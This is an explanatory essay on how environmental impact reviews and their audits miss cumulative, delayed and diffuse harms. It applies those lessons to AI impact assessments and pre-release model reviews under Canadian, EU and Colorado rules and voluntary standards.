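# Why impact reviews miss cumulative, delayed and diffuse harms, and what AI impact assessment can learn

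## What an impact review does and which harms are at issue

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a procedure for working out how a proposed road, dam, mine or factory would affect its surroundings before a public authority decides whether to allow it. It is one form of consequence review, which is any structured examination of a project's or product's likely effects before approval or release. Most countries now require EIAs for at least some projects, according to UN Environment's *Assessing Environmental Impacts* (2018), a survey of national laws. The requirement is largely procedural, in that decision-makers receive information about environmental effects but generally remain free to give more weight to jobs or electricity.

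The procedure began in the United States with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970 (Congressional Research Service, *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*). *Environmental Impact Assessment* (Ortolano and Shepherd, 1995) traces the law to a growing recognition in the late 1960s that the federal government was causing serious environmental damage. The agencies that built dams, highways and power facilities had no duty to take that damage into account. NEPA required them to write a "detailed statement" of the environmental effects of any major action, which became known as an environmental impact statement (EIS). By the early 1990s more than 40 countries had environmental impact assessment (EIA) programmes. Some borrowed the American wording, while others, such as China's, adapted the idea to local institutions. Aid agencies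 spread the practice further by requiring assessments for the projects they funded.

Harm that builds up from many small decisions was one of the original reasons for NEPA. Witnesses who urged Congress to pass the law complained that the country was shaping its environment in "small but steady increments". The passage is repeated in *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a handbook from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that NEPA created. In *History of the Cumulative Effects Analysis Requirement Under NEPA*, Schultz (2012) also concludes from the legislative history that Congress meant such effects to be central.

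### The steps of an EIA

Suppose a company wants to build a small hydroelectric dam on a salmon river. The authority first decides whether the dam needs an EIA at all, a step called screening. Some laws list the types and sizes of project that need one, some leave it to case-by-case judgement, and many mix the two. Under the European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), projects on one list always need an EIA. For projects on a second list, each member state either judges case by case, using information from the developer, or sets thresholds in advance. In the United States, agencies often use a shorter document, the environmental assessment, to decide whether a full EIS is needed. According to the Council on Environmental Quality, a typical year in the 1990s saw 45,000 environmental assessments and 450 full statements, so the short document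 was usually the whole review.

The next step is scoping, which sets the effects, places, periods and people the review will cover. For the dam, someone has to decide whether the study area ends at the edge of the reservoir or takes in the whole river basin, and whether the forecast runs for five years or fifty. They also have to choose the valued components, which are the things the review is meant to protect, such as the salmon population or the quality of the water downstream. In the United States, the responsible federal agency has traditionally run scoping and opened it to the public. In the European Union, the developer can ask the authority for an opinion on scope, and some member states make that opinion compulsory. Boundaries that are too narrow leave out things that matter, but widening them too far makes the analysis unmanageable.

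The analysts then describe the baseline, the conditions against which they will measure change. They might use this year's salmon count, the count before anyone dammed the river, or a projection of future counts if the company doesn't build. A loss that looks small compared with this year's count can be part of a very large loss compared with the count before any dams.

Specialists make the predictions in an impact review. A fish biologist might predict the effects on salmon, and an acoustics expert the noise of construction. Their methods come from ordinary science and engineering, but Ortolano and Shepherd cite surveys in which specialists often relied on professional judgement and worded their forecasts too vaguely for anyone to check later. When they used mathematical models, the reports tended to give too little detail for a reader to trace an error.

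Reviewers then judge which predicted effects matter. A significance threshold is the size below which they treat an effect as not mattering to the decision. It may be a legal pollution limit, a percentage of a fish population or an expert's opinion. It is easy to confuse with an ecological threshold, which is the level of stress beyond which the salmon population starts to decline. Ideally, the significance threshold would be based on the ecological one. But the Council on Environmental Quality concedes that the ecological threshold is often hard to determine, and suggests comparing the total effect with regional or national goals when it is unknown.

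The applicant usually prepares the report that contains all this. UN Environment found that in most countries the company or agency proposing the project is responsible for conducting the EIA. It commonly hires consultants, whom many governments license or register. Because the applicant also pays for the work, UN Environment lists bias in favour of the project among the known weaknesses of EIAs. To limit this bias, the European Union requires the developer to use competent experts and the authority to have enough expertise of its own to examine their work. The US agency rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) gave the applicant a smaller role. An applicant could draft the shorter environmental assessment if the agency made its own evaluation and took responsibility for the result, but the agency or a contractor it selected had to prepare a full EIS.

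The authority also consults other public bodies and the public. Many countries do this once the report is written, and some also do it during scoping. People in the European Union get at least 30 days to comment on the report. Member states must ensure that the public is told about the project electronically and through public notices or other suitable means, and that the relevant information is available online through a central portal or other easily accessible points. Each member state decides the detailed arrangements. The directive's examples, posting notices within a certain radius of the site and publishing in local newspapers, are good ways to reach people who live nearby.

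The authority then decides whether to permit the project. In the European Union, it must give a reasoned conclusion on the project's significant effects and include it in the permission, along with any environmental conditions. In the United States, NEPA requires agencies to consider the effects but does not require a particular response. Outright refusal is not the usual outcome anywhere. Ortolano and Shepherd report that the most common benefit of an EIA is measures to reduce the damage (perhaps a fish ladder for the dam), because the assessment often starts after the sponsor has chosen the project's type, size and location.

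The last step is follow-up, which means monitoring after approval, with the duty or power to act on the findings. The *Generalised EIA Process Flowchart* from the International Association for Impact Assessment, the field's professional body, ends with implementation and follow-up, and notes that the information gained should improve future EIAs. UN Environment found that newer laws put more emphasis on follow-up, but that most of the effort still goes into the period before the decision and that people tend to treat the report as the end product.

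Reviews of artificial intelligence follow much the same outline. An AI impact assessment is a consequence review of an AI system's use in a particular setting, such as a tutoring program in a group of schools. A pre-release review is the testing and sign-off that an AI developer completes before releasing a model or an update. *Measuring Justice*, a set of field notes from the American research institute Data & Society, explains that AI impact assessments descend in part from environmental ones. The institute's researchers ran into the old scoping problem of where to set an assessment's boundaries in space and time. One notable difference is that in a pre-release review, the developer is normally the applicant, the author of the report and the deciding authority.

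### Cumulative, delayed and diffuse harm

Cumulative harm is the combined harm from many actions. US federal regulators issued the best-known definition in 1978, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cumulative impact* (2010) preserves it. It adds the effect of the project under review to the effects of everything else that people have done, are doing or can reasonably be expected to do, whoever they are. It also says that individually minor actions can be significant together over time. The definition no longer has regulatory force in the United States, because the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized the withdrawal of the rules that contained it. However, IAIA's *Cumulative Effects Assessment and Management* gives an almost identical definition, which it describes as the common one among practitioners,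 and discusses its use in Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand.

Suppose the dam lets 98 percent of migrating salmon past, and the review's significance threshold is a loss of 5 percent. The dam passes its review. If 20 such dams are built on the same river and reviewed separately, each one passes, but only about 67 percent of the salmon get past all of them (0.98 to the 20th power). The dams together stop about a third of the run, even though no single review contains a mistake.

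The Council on Environmental Quality describes the basic mechanism of cumulative effects as crowding, in which a second disturbance arrives before a river or forest has recovered from the first. Sometimes the effects add up, as when farms, households and factories all draw on one aquifer. Sometimes they interact, as when fertiliser runoff and warm water from a power plant together set off an algal bloom that removes more oxygen from a river than the two would remove separately.

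In an AI assessment, the valued component might be pupils' ability to write unaided. One homework assistant in one subject might barely affect it, so a review of that assistant alone would find almost no harm. But the same pupils may also have writing aids in their word processor, their phone and every other school subject, and together these tools could leave them very few chances to practise.

A delayed harm appears only after the period that the review examined, so whether a harm counts as delayed depends on the review. Damage in year twelve is delayed if the analysts looked ten years ahead, but not if they looked twenty. The standard environmental example is a mine, which can go on draining acid long after the company has stopped digging. In AI, a hospital might adopt a system for reading scans and see accuracy rise in the first year, which is all that the assessment covers. Ten years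 later, the radiologists who trained alongside the system may no longer be able to catch its errors.

Diffuse harm is spread over so many people or places that each bears little of it. Sulphur from a power station's chimney can fall as acid rain across a whole region, with each lake receiving a small dose. Similarly, a government benefits office might install a chatbot whose slightly incomplete answers waste half an hour for each of a million claimants. Together they would lose 500,000 hours, but hardly any of them would lose enough to file a complaint.

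Harm is cumulative when it has several causes, delayed when it appears long after them, and diffuse when it is spread across many people. Each can occur without the others. If three factories empty the aquifer under a single village within one summer, the harm is cumulative but neither delayed nor diffuse. A lone mine that poisons one stream decades after it closes causes only delayed harm, and a lone power station whose fumes slightly irritate a million people's lungs today causes only diffuse harm. The three often occur together. Climate change has countless sources, takes decades to appear and harms people everywhere, and the loss of writing skill, if it happened, would combine all three on a smaller scale.

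Official classifications tend to group these harms together. The Council on Environmental Quality lists delayed effects, and effects that occur far from their source, as types of cumulative effect. It is better to keep them separate when repairing a review, because the remedies differ. Counting the other dams on the river would reveal the loss of salmon, but the review would need a longer forecast to catch the acid from the mine, because counting other mines would not reveal it.

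### Stakeholders and what a review studies

A stakeholder is a person or organisation that a decision would affect or that has an interest in it. The European Union uses "public concerned" in nearly the same sense, and automatically includes environmental organisations that meet national requirements. A review is stakeholder-driven to the extent that the people who come forward shape what it studies.

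American scoping was partly designed to follow the concerns people raised. *Scoping Guidance* (Yost, 1981), a memorandum from the general counsel of the Council on Environmental Quality, advised federal agencies to use scoping to learn what worried the public and other agencies, and to spend less time on "issues which cause no concern". It warned that anyone who held back a point they could reasonably have raised would have a hard time prevailing later, in the process or in court. Under the Council's 1997 handbook, analysts should similarly widen the boundaries of a cumulative study until the effects are no longer significant, or until they "are no longer of interest to affected parties". Read literally, this rule excludes harms that interest nobody.

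Still, no review under these rules depends on stakeholders alone. Yost also reminded agencies that they had to assess every significant effect, including any discovered after scoping. The European Union requires each EIA to address significant effects on a fixed list of subjects, including human health, biodiversity, water and climate, whether or not anyone has asked about them. Stakeholders sometimes catch what the analysts missed. The Council on Environmental Quality describes one such case, involving the EIS for a highway expansion. State coastal managers said the EIS left out the development that the road would attract, which would exceed the state's planning limits by 100 percent.

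So reliance on stakeholders is one of several possible reasons that reviews miss these harms. If each review considered one dam and ignored losses under 5 percent, all 20 dams would pass even with every angler on the salmon river at every meeting. The acid from the mine may be missed when someone picks a ten-year forecast, or years later when nobody is left to test the water. At which step does the process miss each kind of harm?

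## What audits of past environmental reviews found

A post-audit compares the predictions in an old environmental review with what happened. Researchers have done few of them. Teigland (2000), in *Impact Assessments as Policy and Learning Instrument*, estimated that impact reports around the world contained several hundred thousand predictions, and that few people had tried to check any. The three best-known audits, published between 1987 and 2000, covered the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom. Their results seem at first to favour the reviews.

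### How accurate the predictions were

Paul Culhane reported the American audit in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), a volume of conference papers. The audit team chose 29 environmental impact statements from a random sample of 150 that federal agencies had filed between 1974 and 1978. The 29 statements covered projects that included dams, highways, nuclear facilities and housing developments, and they contained 1,105 forecasts. The team favoured projects that agencies had carried out before 1979, so that about five years of evidence would exist. They selected a range of physical, biological, economic and social effects, searched the records of agencies and local governments, and interviewed 120 people who knew the projects. They judged 239 impacts in total.

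The statements rarely gave Culhane's team much to check. Fewer than a quarter of the forecasts contained a number, nearly two-thirds were purely verbal, and only one of the 1,105 included a numerical probability. For an apartment complex in St. Paul, Minnesota, officials wrote that the local schools had "sufficient capacity" for the extra pupils. Enrolment at the nearest school had fallen from almost 600 to about 300, so the forecast would have held even if enrolment had doubled. Culhane had planned a statistical analysis, but the forecasts were too vague and the data too uneven, so the team rated each case by hand.

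| Outcome compared with the forecast | Impacts | Share of 239 |
|---|---|---|
| Close, or complicated but basically accurate | 69 | 29% |
| Within the range of a vague forecast | 64 | 27% |
| No effect forecast, and none visible in the data | 12 | 5% |
| Obvious in advance, or not yet due | 9 | 4% |
| Larger or smaller than forecast | 35 | 15% |
| An effect forecast, but none visible in the data | 18 | 8% |
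| Disputed, spurious or otherwise mostly inaccurate | 9 | 4% |
| Beneficial effect missed or badly understated | 3 | 1% |
| Harmful effect missed or badly understated | 5 | 2% |
| Inconsistent with the forecast | 15 | 6% |

Few of the forecasts were clearly wrong, but those that passed did so almost as often because they were vague as because they were close to what happened. Culhane deliberately used a double negative, "not inaccurate", to describe them. One of the wrong forecasts was for a housing development next to a firing range in Virginia, where officials had ruled out any possibility of bullets overshooting the range. In April 1983, a few dozen bullets fired by a group of military police hit the neighbouring houses and yards.

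The forecasts that had caused controversy were the least accurate. On a four-point scale, the average rating was 2.8 for all impacts and 2.3 for controversial ones, and none of the controversial forecasts was rated "close". The controversy may not have made the forecasts worse, since people may fight hardest over effects that are difficult to predict. Still, public attention can evidently get an effect included in a review without ensuring that the forecast is accurate.

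Buckley (1991), in *Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia*, excluded vague predictions by keeping only those that gave a number and that monitoring data could test. Buckley scored each prediction by dividing the smaller of the predicted and actual values by the larger, so a perfect prediction scores 100 percent. If a company predicted 10 tonnes of dust a year from its quarry and the quarry produced 25, the score would be 40 percent. The average score was 44 percent, which means that a typical prediction was off by a factor of a little more than two. The standard error was 5 percentage points, which puts the likely range for the underlying average at roughly 34 to 54 percent.

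The predictions Buckley audited were less accurate when they underestimated an impact, which is the more serious kind of error. They scored 33 percent on average when the impact proved more severe than expected, and 53 percent when it was as severe as expected or milder. For an underestimate, a score of 33 percent means that the actual impact was about three times the predicted one.

The British results look much better. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, used site visits, interviews and documents to examine 865 predictions that developers' assessors had made for 28 projects. They could audit 488 of the predictions and judged 383 of those accurate or nearly accurate, a success rate of about 79 percent. The other 377 could not be audited, so the success rate for all 865 could be anywhere from 44 percent, if none of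 the 377 were right, to 88 percent, if all of them were. Buckley's figure, also 44 percent, measures something else.

Wood and colleagues said they could not audit the 377 predictions mainly because of missing data, vague or ambiguous wording, and "time dependency", which presumably means that the effect wasn't due yet. Predictions about harms that arrive late or that nobody measures are especially likely to fall into this group.

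A smaller Norwegian study, *Prediksjoner, usikkerhet og etterprøvbarhet i fagutredninger og konsekvensutredninger* (Tennøy, Kværner and Gjerstad, 2003), examined the accuracy and uncertainty of predictions in 14 cases on transport, air pollution and groundwater. The work later appeared as *Uncertainty in environmental impact assessment predictions* (2006). Of 15 traffic forecasts, 12 came within 30 percent of the measured value, but only 4 came within 10 percent. All three air pollution forecasts fell inside their stated ranges. The single groundwater forecast, for the development of Oslo's Gardermoen airport, was wrong by far more than expected.

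Tennøy and colleagues also checked whether anyone had warned decision-makers about possible errors. They found no description of uncertainty in 4 of 15 technical reports by specialists, 7 of 11 impact statements based on such reports, and 7 of 13 planning and decision papers. A forecast could therefore look more certain to politicians than to the specialist who made it. The researchers listed a wrong focus in scoping among the causes of error.

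More recent audits tend to be narrower. Tumbler RidgeLines' *Environmental Impact Assessments not living up to promise, says study* (2023) describes one that covered only the economic promises made for three coal mines in British Columbia. The mines produced 59 percent of the jobs and 34 percent of the corporate tax revenue that had been forecast. That fits the American audit, in which economic forecasts were slightly less accurate than the rest.

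Gerrard (2009), in *The Effect of NEPA Outside the Courtroom*, finds this record fairly reassuring. Gerrard sees the purpose of the American law as improving government decisions and giving everyone affected a voice, with perfect documents only a means to that. Teigland had concluded from the audits available in 2000 that most predictions were vague and often failed. Much of the disagreement is probably about how to count vague forecasts. In the American audit, 154 of the 239 impacts (64 percent) fell into the top two ranks of the four-point scale, but only 69 (29 percent) reached the highest. Gerrard's reading seems fair to me with regard to gross errors in forecasting local effects that someone measured within a few years, though an error of a factor of two is large if the forecast concerns a toxic metal.

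### Why the auditors found so few surprises

The audits are harder to reconcile with the claim that reviews miss certain harms altogether. The 120 American interviews identified only three impacts that no forecast had predicted, two of them minor and beneficial. Wood and colleagues found six more, for a total of nine in 57 projects. EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, likewise reports that reviewers often over- or underestimate impacts but rarely fail to identify them. If reviews regularly overlooked whole kinds of harm, the auditors would probably have found more unpredicted impacts.

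Audits that check each project's predictions separately can miss cumulative harm. Suppose an auditor visits each of the 20 dams on a salmon river. Every review predicted that 98 percent of the salmon reaching its dam would get past it, and the fish counts confirm this. The auditor awards 20 perfect scores and records no unanticipated impacts, although a third of the run is gone. The loss doesn't appear in any of the audits because it is the combined effect of all 20 dams.

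An auditor could do better if the reviews had predicted the combined loss, because that prediction could be tested. *Characterizing environmental impact statements for road projects in North Carolina, USA* (Carrasco, Blank and Sills, 2006) examined 43 road statements from 1980 to 1999. It found that every statement evaluated indirect and cumulative impacts, but that these were "addressed only conceptually". An auditor can't measure the accuracy of a general remark that several roads may together affect a forest.

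Long lists of impacts and vague wording also make it harder for anything to count as unanticipated. Culhane counted 188 types of impact in the 29 statements, and 11 of the forecasts referred to "environmental impacts" without specifying which.

Audits can also miss diffuse harm because the auditors look near the project. The American team had about four informants per project. They would know about stray bullets, which the *Washington Post* also reported. But someone who knows a power station well may not know how its sulphur affects a lake 300 kilometres away. Even an auditor who went to the lake might not be able to see the effect in the data. In 18 of the 239 American cases, an agency had forecast some effect, but the measurements varied too much for the team to detect one. Data that noisy would also hide an unpredicted effect of the same size.

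Audits can come too early to judge forecasts of delayed harm. Five years of evidence, for example, can't settle a forecast about year twelve. Culhane put four impacts that had not yet occurred in the second-best rank, reasoning that the auditors had the burden of proving a forecast wrong. That is fair to the agencies, but it means a delayed harm can raise an audit score until the harm occurs.

These problems are worse when nobody has monitored the impacts. The American team found no adequate information on 29 percent of the impacts they tried to check. Of the 89 data series they assembled, 42 were economic and only 9 biological. The one harmful surprise in their interviews came from dredging in Tacoma Harbour, which stirred up toxic sediment. People recognised the harm only because later studies had shown that the sediment was toxic.

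Auditors would find roughly as few surprises whether or not the reviews had missed cumulative, delayed or diffuse harms, so a low count is weak evidence either way.

### Studies that start from the harm

A researcher can avoid part of this problem by choosing a harm first and then checking what the reviews predicted about it. In the same conference volume, Thompson and Wetzel did this for the 1853–55 surveys of possible railway routes across the United States. The surveyors reported on gradients, snow depth, fuel and cost, but never mentioned that the railway might help to nearly wipe out the continent's most important wildlife species, evidently the bison. An auditor who checked only their listed findings could have rated the surveys highly. However, the surveys were very different from a modern EIA, and nobody had asked the surveyors to protect wildlife.

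*Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006) is the most relevant modern study of delayed harm and covers 25 American metal mines. In nearly all the impact statements that the researchers reviewed, analysts predicted acceptable water quality once protective measures were in place. With few exceptions, regulators could not have approved the mines without such a prediction. At 19 of the 25 mines, mining later polluted surface water or groundwater beyond legal standards. Nine mines had developed acid drainage by the time of the study, and for eight of them the analysts had underestimated or ignored the potential for it.

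Forecasts were often more accurate before analysts took protective measures into account. Of the 15 mines that polluted surface water beyond the standards, analysts had predicted low impact at only 4 without these measures, but at 11 with them. Kuipers and colleagues concluded that failed mitigation was the most common cause of the damage. The American audit's finding that agencies generally kept their promises to mitigate does not necessarily contradict this, because a company can build the liner it promised and still have acid in the stream 15 years later. Culhane's team often checked only whether someone had carried out a measure, such as monitoring the vibration from blasting.

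The mining study has weaknesses. The campaign group Earthworks made it possible, and the researchers chose mines partly because their water data were easy to get. Regulators may keep better records on mines that are already in trouble, which would exaggerate the failure rate. But the researchers found the 25 mines similar to the wider group in location, type and climate, and some mines with clean water in 2006 may have polluted it since. I expect the true rate is lower than 19 in 25, but even half that rate would be hard to reconcile with forecasts of acceptable water at nearly every mine.

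For *Ecological impact assessments fail to reduce risk of bat casualties* (2016), Lintott, Richardson and colleagues searched for dead bats at 46 British wind farms and obtained the ecological assessments for 29. In 18 of those assessments, the assessors had decided that no bat survey was necessary or that the wind farm would have no significant effect on protected species. Bats had died at half of the 18 sites, at rates of 1 to 64 a month in late summer and early autumn. The risk that assessors perceived did not significantly predict the number of deaths. The highest casualty rate was at a site where assessors had identified a risk and taken measures against it.

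A few dead bats at one wind farm may be insignificant, so some of those 9 assessments may have been right. Whether the deaths matter depends on how many bats die across the region's wind farms and how fast the population can replace them. Counting carcasses at each site can't show this, even when the auditors do the counting.

The closest thing to an audit of a cumulative harm is a study of caribou in Canada, where 28 of 57 populations are declining, mainly because forestry, mining, and oil and gas development have changed their habitat. *Extirpation despite regulation* (Collard, Dempsey and Holmberg, 2020) covers 65 environmental assessments, decided between 1995 and 2017, of projects that might significantly harm caribou. Governments approved 64 of the projects and rejected one, a gold and copper mine, because of its effect on water quality. Most approvals relied on measures that were supposed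 to make the harm to caribou insignificant, although hardly anyone had tested whether such measures work.

The approved projects included Brule, one of the three coal mines that provided fewer jobs than promised. Its assessors predicted that the project area would lose all of its moderately good caribou habitat, but classed the effect as insignificant or minimal. An auditor who later found the habitat gone would have to rate that prediction as accurate.

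In these cases the reviewers discussed the caribou, predicted some damage and then discounted it, so the failure came in judging significance, not in scoping. Collard and colleagues could not have found many scoping failures, because they only collected assessments that discussed harm to caribou. They also chose a species that was already in trouble. Their study shows that a long series of approvals can accompany a decline, but it doesn't estimate how often reviews go wrong in this way or how much of the decline the 64 projects caused.

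### What would count against the claim

To test fairly whether reviews handle cumulative, delayed and diffuse harms worse than local and immediate ones, researchers would need to study both kinds. They could take a river basin with several decades of independent monitoring and list its main environmental changes, rather than starting from known disasters. They would trace each change to the projects that contributed to it, then check whether the reviews of those projects had forecast the change before approval, with roughly the right size and timing. Ideally, the people scoring the forecasts wouldn't know the outcomes. Because reviewers could avoid missing any harm by always predicting it, the researchers would also need to count false alarms.

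The claim would be wrong if the reviewers had forecast the combined loss of salmon about as well as they forecast the construction noise. It would also be doubtful if they had usually forecast the loss and officials had approved the dams anyway. In that case the decisions would be at fault, and better forecasts would not have saved the fish.

None of the audits described here made this comparison. The American and British ones began with the predictions, while the studies of mines, bats and caribou each began with a single kind of harm that people already had reason to worry about. Monitoring one project thoroughly is possible, and Culhane describes a team of university scientists who began studying a Wisconsin power station before it was finished. But a cumulative harm would require similar records for every project that contributed to it. There is fairly strong evidence that reviews of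 American metal mines predict delayed water pollution badly. The audits don't establish how well reviews predict cumulative and diffuse harms, and the better evidence on those comes from how the reviews tried to analyse them.

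## What today's AI impact assessments and pre-release reviews examine

AI reviews are too recent to have a track record like that of environmental reviews for dams and mines. But most of their rules and forms are public, and a harm that an assessor is not required to consider is unlikely to appear in the report. Five questions from the environmental cases apply to every AI review: what unit the assessor reviews, what baseline it is compared against, what period the review covers, what threshold makes an effect significant, and who checks afterwards.

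### Organisations that use AI

Canadian federal departments have to fill in a questionnaire before they let software make or support decisions about people. The May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If the mitigation score is at least 80 percent of its maximum, officials deduct 15 percent from the risk score. They then convert the risk score to a percentage of its maximum. Each quarter of that scale is one impact level, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact).

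Under the 2023 text of the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system's level determines its safeguards. A Level I system needs no outside review. From Level II up, the department normally has to consult at least one outside expert and publish the findings. From Level III up, a human has to make the final decision and the head of the department has to approve the system. Level IV requires two experts and approval by the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee.

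The score depends partly on how sensitive the system's data are, so it does not always track harm. Questions about the system's effects on rights, health, income and ecosystems carry 52 of the 169 points, while questions about its data, such as whether it uses personal information, carry 55. A system that earned every point for its effects and none for anything else would score 31 percent, which is only Level II, though in practice a system with such severe effects would probably score points elsewhere too.

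Officials who do not know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score, which is particularly unhelpful for assessing delayed harm. Suppose a system would score 95 points (56 percent, Level III) if officials knew every answer. If unknown answers lower its score by 12 points, it scores 83 (49 percent, Level II), and a human does not have to make the final decision. The rule spares officials from guessing, and they must complete the form again before launch, when they should know more. But effects that appear ten years later will still be unknown at launch.

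The Canadian government's algorithmic impact assessment form covers one project at a time. In one of the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, from an older version of the questionnaire, a machine-learning system for managing work on benefit claims has a risk score of 30. That put it in Level I, which required no outside review or public notice. If twenty systems with the same score dealt with the same claimants, all of them would stay in Level I, because officials do not add scores across projects.

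Many systems never reach the questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the duty to complete it applies to administrative decisions, meaning those that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The benefits chatbot that wastes claimants' time would probably not be covered if it only answered general questions.

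For systems within the scope, the department must monitor outcomes and update its answers on a schedule it chooses. The government suggests more frequent updates when a system affects many clients or its surroundings change quickly. Both are sensible reasons to check more often for diffuse and delayed harm, but the guidance sets no minimum interval.

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will require something similar. It distinguishes providers, which supply AI systems, from deployers, which use them. Under *Article 27*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, some deployers of "high-risk" systems will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using one. The duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

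The deployer has to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It then lists the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, the arrangements for human oversight and the plan for dealing with any harm that occurs. The period it describes is how long the system will be used, not how long its effects might take to appear. A hospital could accurately report that it will use a diagnostic system every day for three years without considering whether its doctors will still be able to read a scan in year ten.

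In education, the list of high-risk uses covers systems that decide admissions, grade pupils or monitor tests for cheating. It probably does not cover a homework assistant that only helps pupils write, so a school could adopt one without any assessment under Article 27.

A 2026 amendment changed both the form of this assessment and its starting date. High-risk duties for most of the listed uses were originally due on 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. A system already on the market by the new date is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by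 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper from European digital rights groups, warns that the exemption gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline. The exemption would also weaken later reviews of cumulative harm. If a town's schools already use ten unassessed systems in December 2027, the eleventh system's assessor will have no earlier reports to use.

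The amendment lets a deployer reuse parts of its data protection impact assessment, a separate review of how an organisation handles personal data, that already meet a requirement of Article 27. This avoids duplicated work, but under the legal text a data protection report cannot replace the Article 27 requirements it does not cover. EDRi is concerned that, in practice, organisations tend to concentrate on data security in these reports. Some harms come from automation itself and have little to do with personal data. For example, a pupil can lose the skill of structuring an essay even if the software handles all personal data correctly.

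The deployer sends the results of the assessment to a national market surveillance authority, but Article 27 does not require the authority to approve them. The deployer also decides whether the assessment is out of date. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. Much will depend on the official questionnaire, which the EU's AI Office has to develop. Mantelero's *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) has already proposed elements for a model template.

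### Colorado's repeal

Colorado nearly became the first US state to require impact assessments for a wide range of AI systems. Its 2024 AI Act covered organisations that use AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or health care, and was due to take effect in June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that dropped the assessments before anyone had to carry one out. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it.

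Supporters of the repeal considered the original law too complicated and expensive to follow. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that Polis objected to the law's "complex compliance regime" even when he signed it in 2024. Industry lobbied against the law, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing that parts of it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection.

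The privacy organisation EPIC makes the case against the repeal in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The legislature also removed the duties to have a risk management programme, report to the state's attorney general and take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. People can still ask for an explanation, a correction of their data or a human review after an unfavourable decision, but EPIC notes that many likely users of the technology are exempt.

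Some companies may keep assessing their systems anyway. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points out that suppliers and users can no longer shift responsibility for discrimination onto each other by contract. Either might therefore want test results to show a court.

The repeal probably matters less for cumulative and diffuse harm than for discrimination, the original law's main target. The replacement is also a poor fit for such harm, because its strongest protections begin when a particular person receives a bad outcome, such as a refused loan. Those protections would not apply to the million claimants who each lose half an hour.

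### Voluntary methods

Two international methods cover a wider range of people who might be harmed. One is HUDERIA, which assesses risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted it in late 2024. An assessor first looks for risk factors in the system's design and setting, then consults people the system might affect, rates the possible harms and plans how to reduce them. The rating depends on how serious each harm would be, how many people it would reach, whether it could be reversed and how likely it is.

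Rating how many people a harm affects separately from how serious it is helps with diffuse harms. The chatbot's wasted half-hours would score low on seriousness but very high on the number of people affected, so an assessor would at least have to notice the million people. However, the method leaves the assessor to decide how a trivial harm to a million people compares with a grave harm to ten.

The other method is ISO/IEC 42005:2025, guidance from the two main international standards bodies on how an organisation can assess an AI system. It covers intended uses, other foreseeable uses and misuses, and effects on individuals, groups and societies. The organisation sets its own thresholds for sensitive uses and decides who must approve the result and when to repeat the assessment. A school authority could therefore follow the guidance by studying pupils' writing over ten years, or by studying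 for one year whether teachers like the software.

### Reviews of models before release

A company that releases a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, does not know every setting in which people will use it. The EU's code of practice for such models is the nearest thing to an official standard for reviewing them before release. Signing the code is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act apply whether or not a company signs. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

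Under the code, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, a developer's staff list the systemic risks that the model could create and write scenarios for each. They test the model, gather other evidence and estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. If they judge the risk unacceptable, they add safeguards and assess the model again. The developer must complete the full process before putting the model on the market and repeat it after certain changes.

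Every developer has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The review covers other risks to health, rights or society only if the developer itself identifies them as systemic. The decline of unaided writing could be included this way, but someone at the company would have to propose it, and colleagues would have to agree that a slow loss of skill is a systemic risk.

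The code does encourage developers to look beyond their own model. Signatories accept that they should extrapolate current adoption rates when identifying risks, which is close to asking what happens if everyone uses such models. The code also suggests drawing evidence from market analyses, forecasts of general trends, and interviews or surveys about a model's effects on people. However, its example of a market analysis concerns the capabilities of competing models. Such an analysis could show that a rival's model writes equally good essays, but not how many essays pupils still write themselves.

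The code's forecasts also concern capabilities more than consequences. Developers estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. When they review their overall safety framework, usually once a year, they consider how they expect to develop and sell models over the next 12 months. Developers could use these exercises to anticipate a more dangerous model, but neither exercise requires them to estimate how ten years of using the present model would affect its users.

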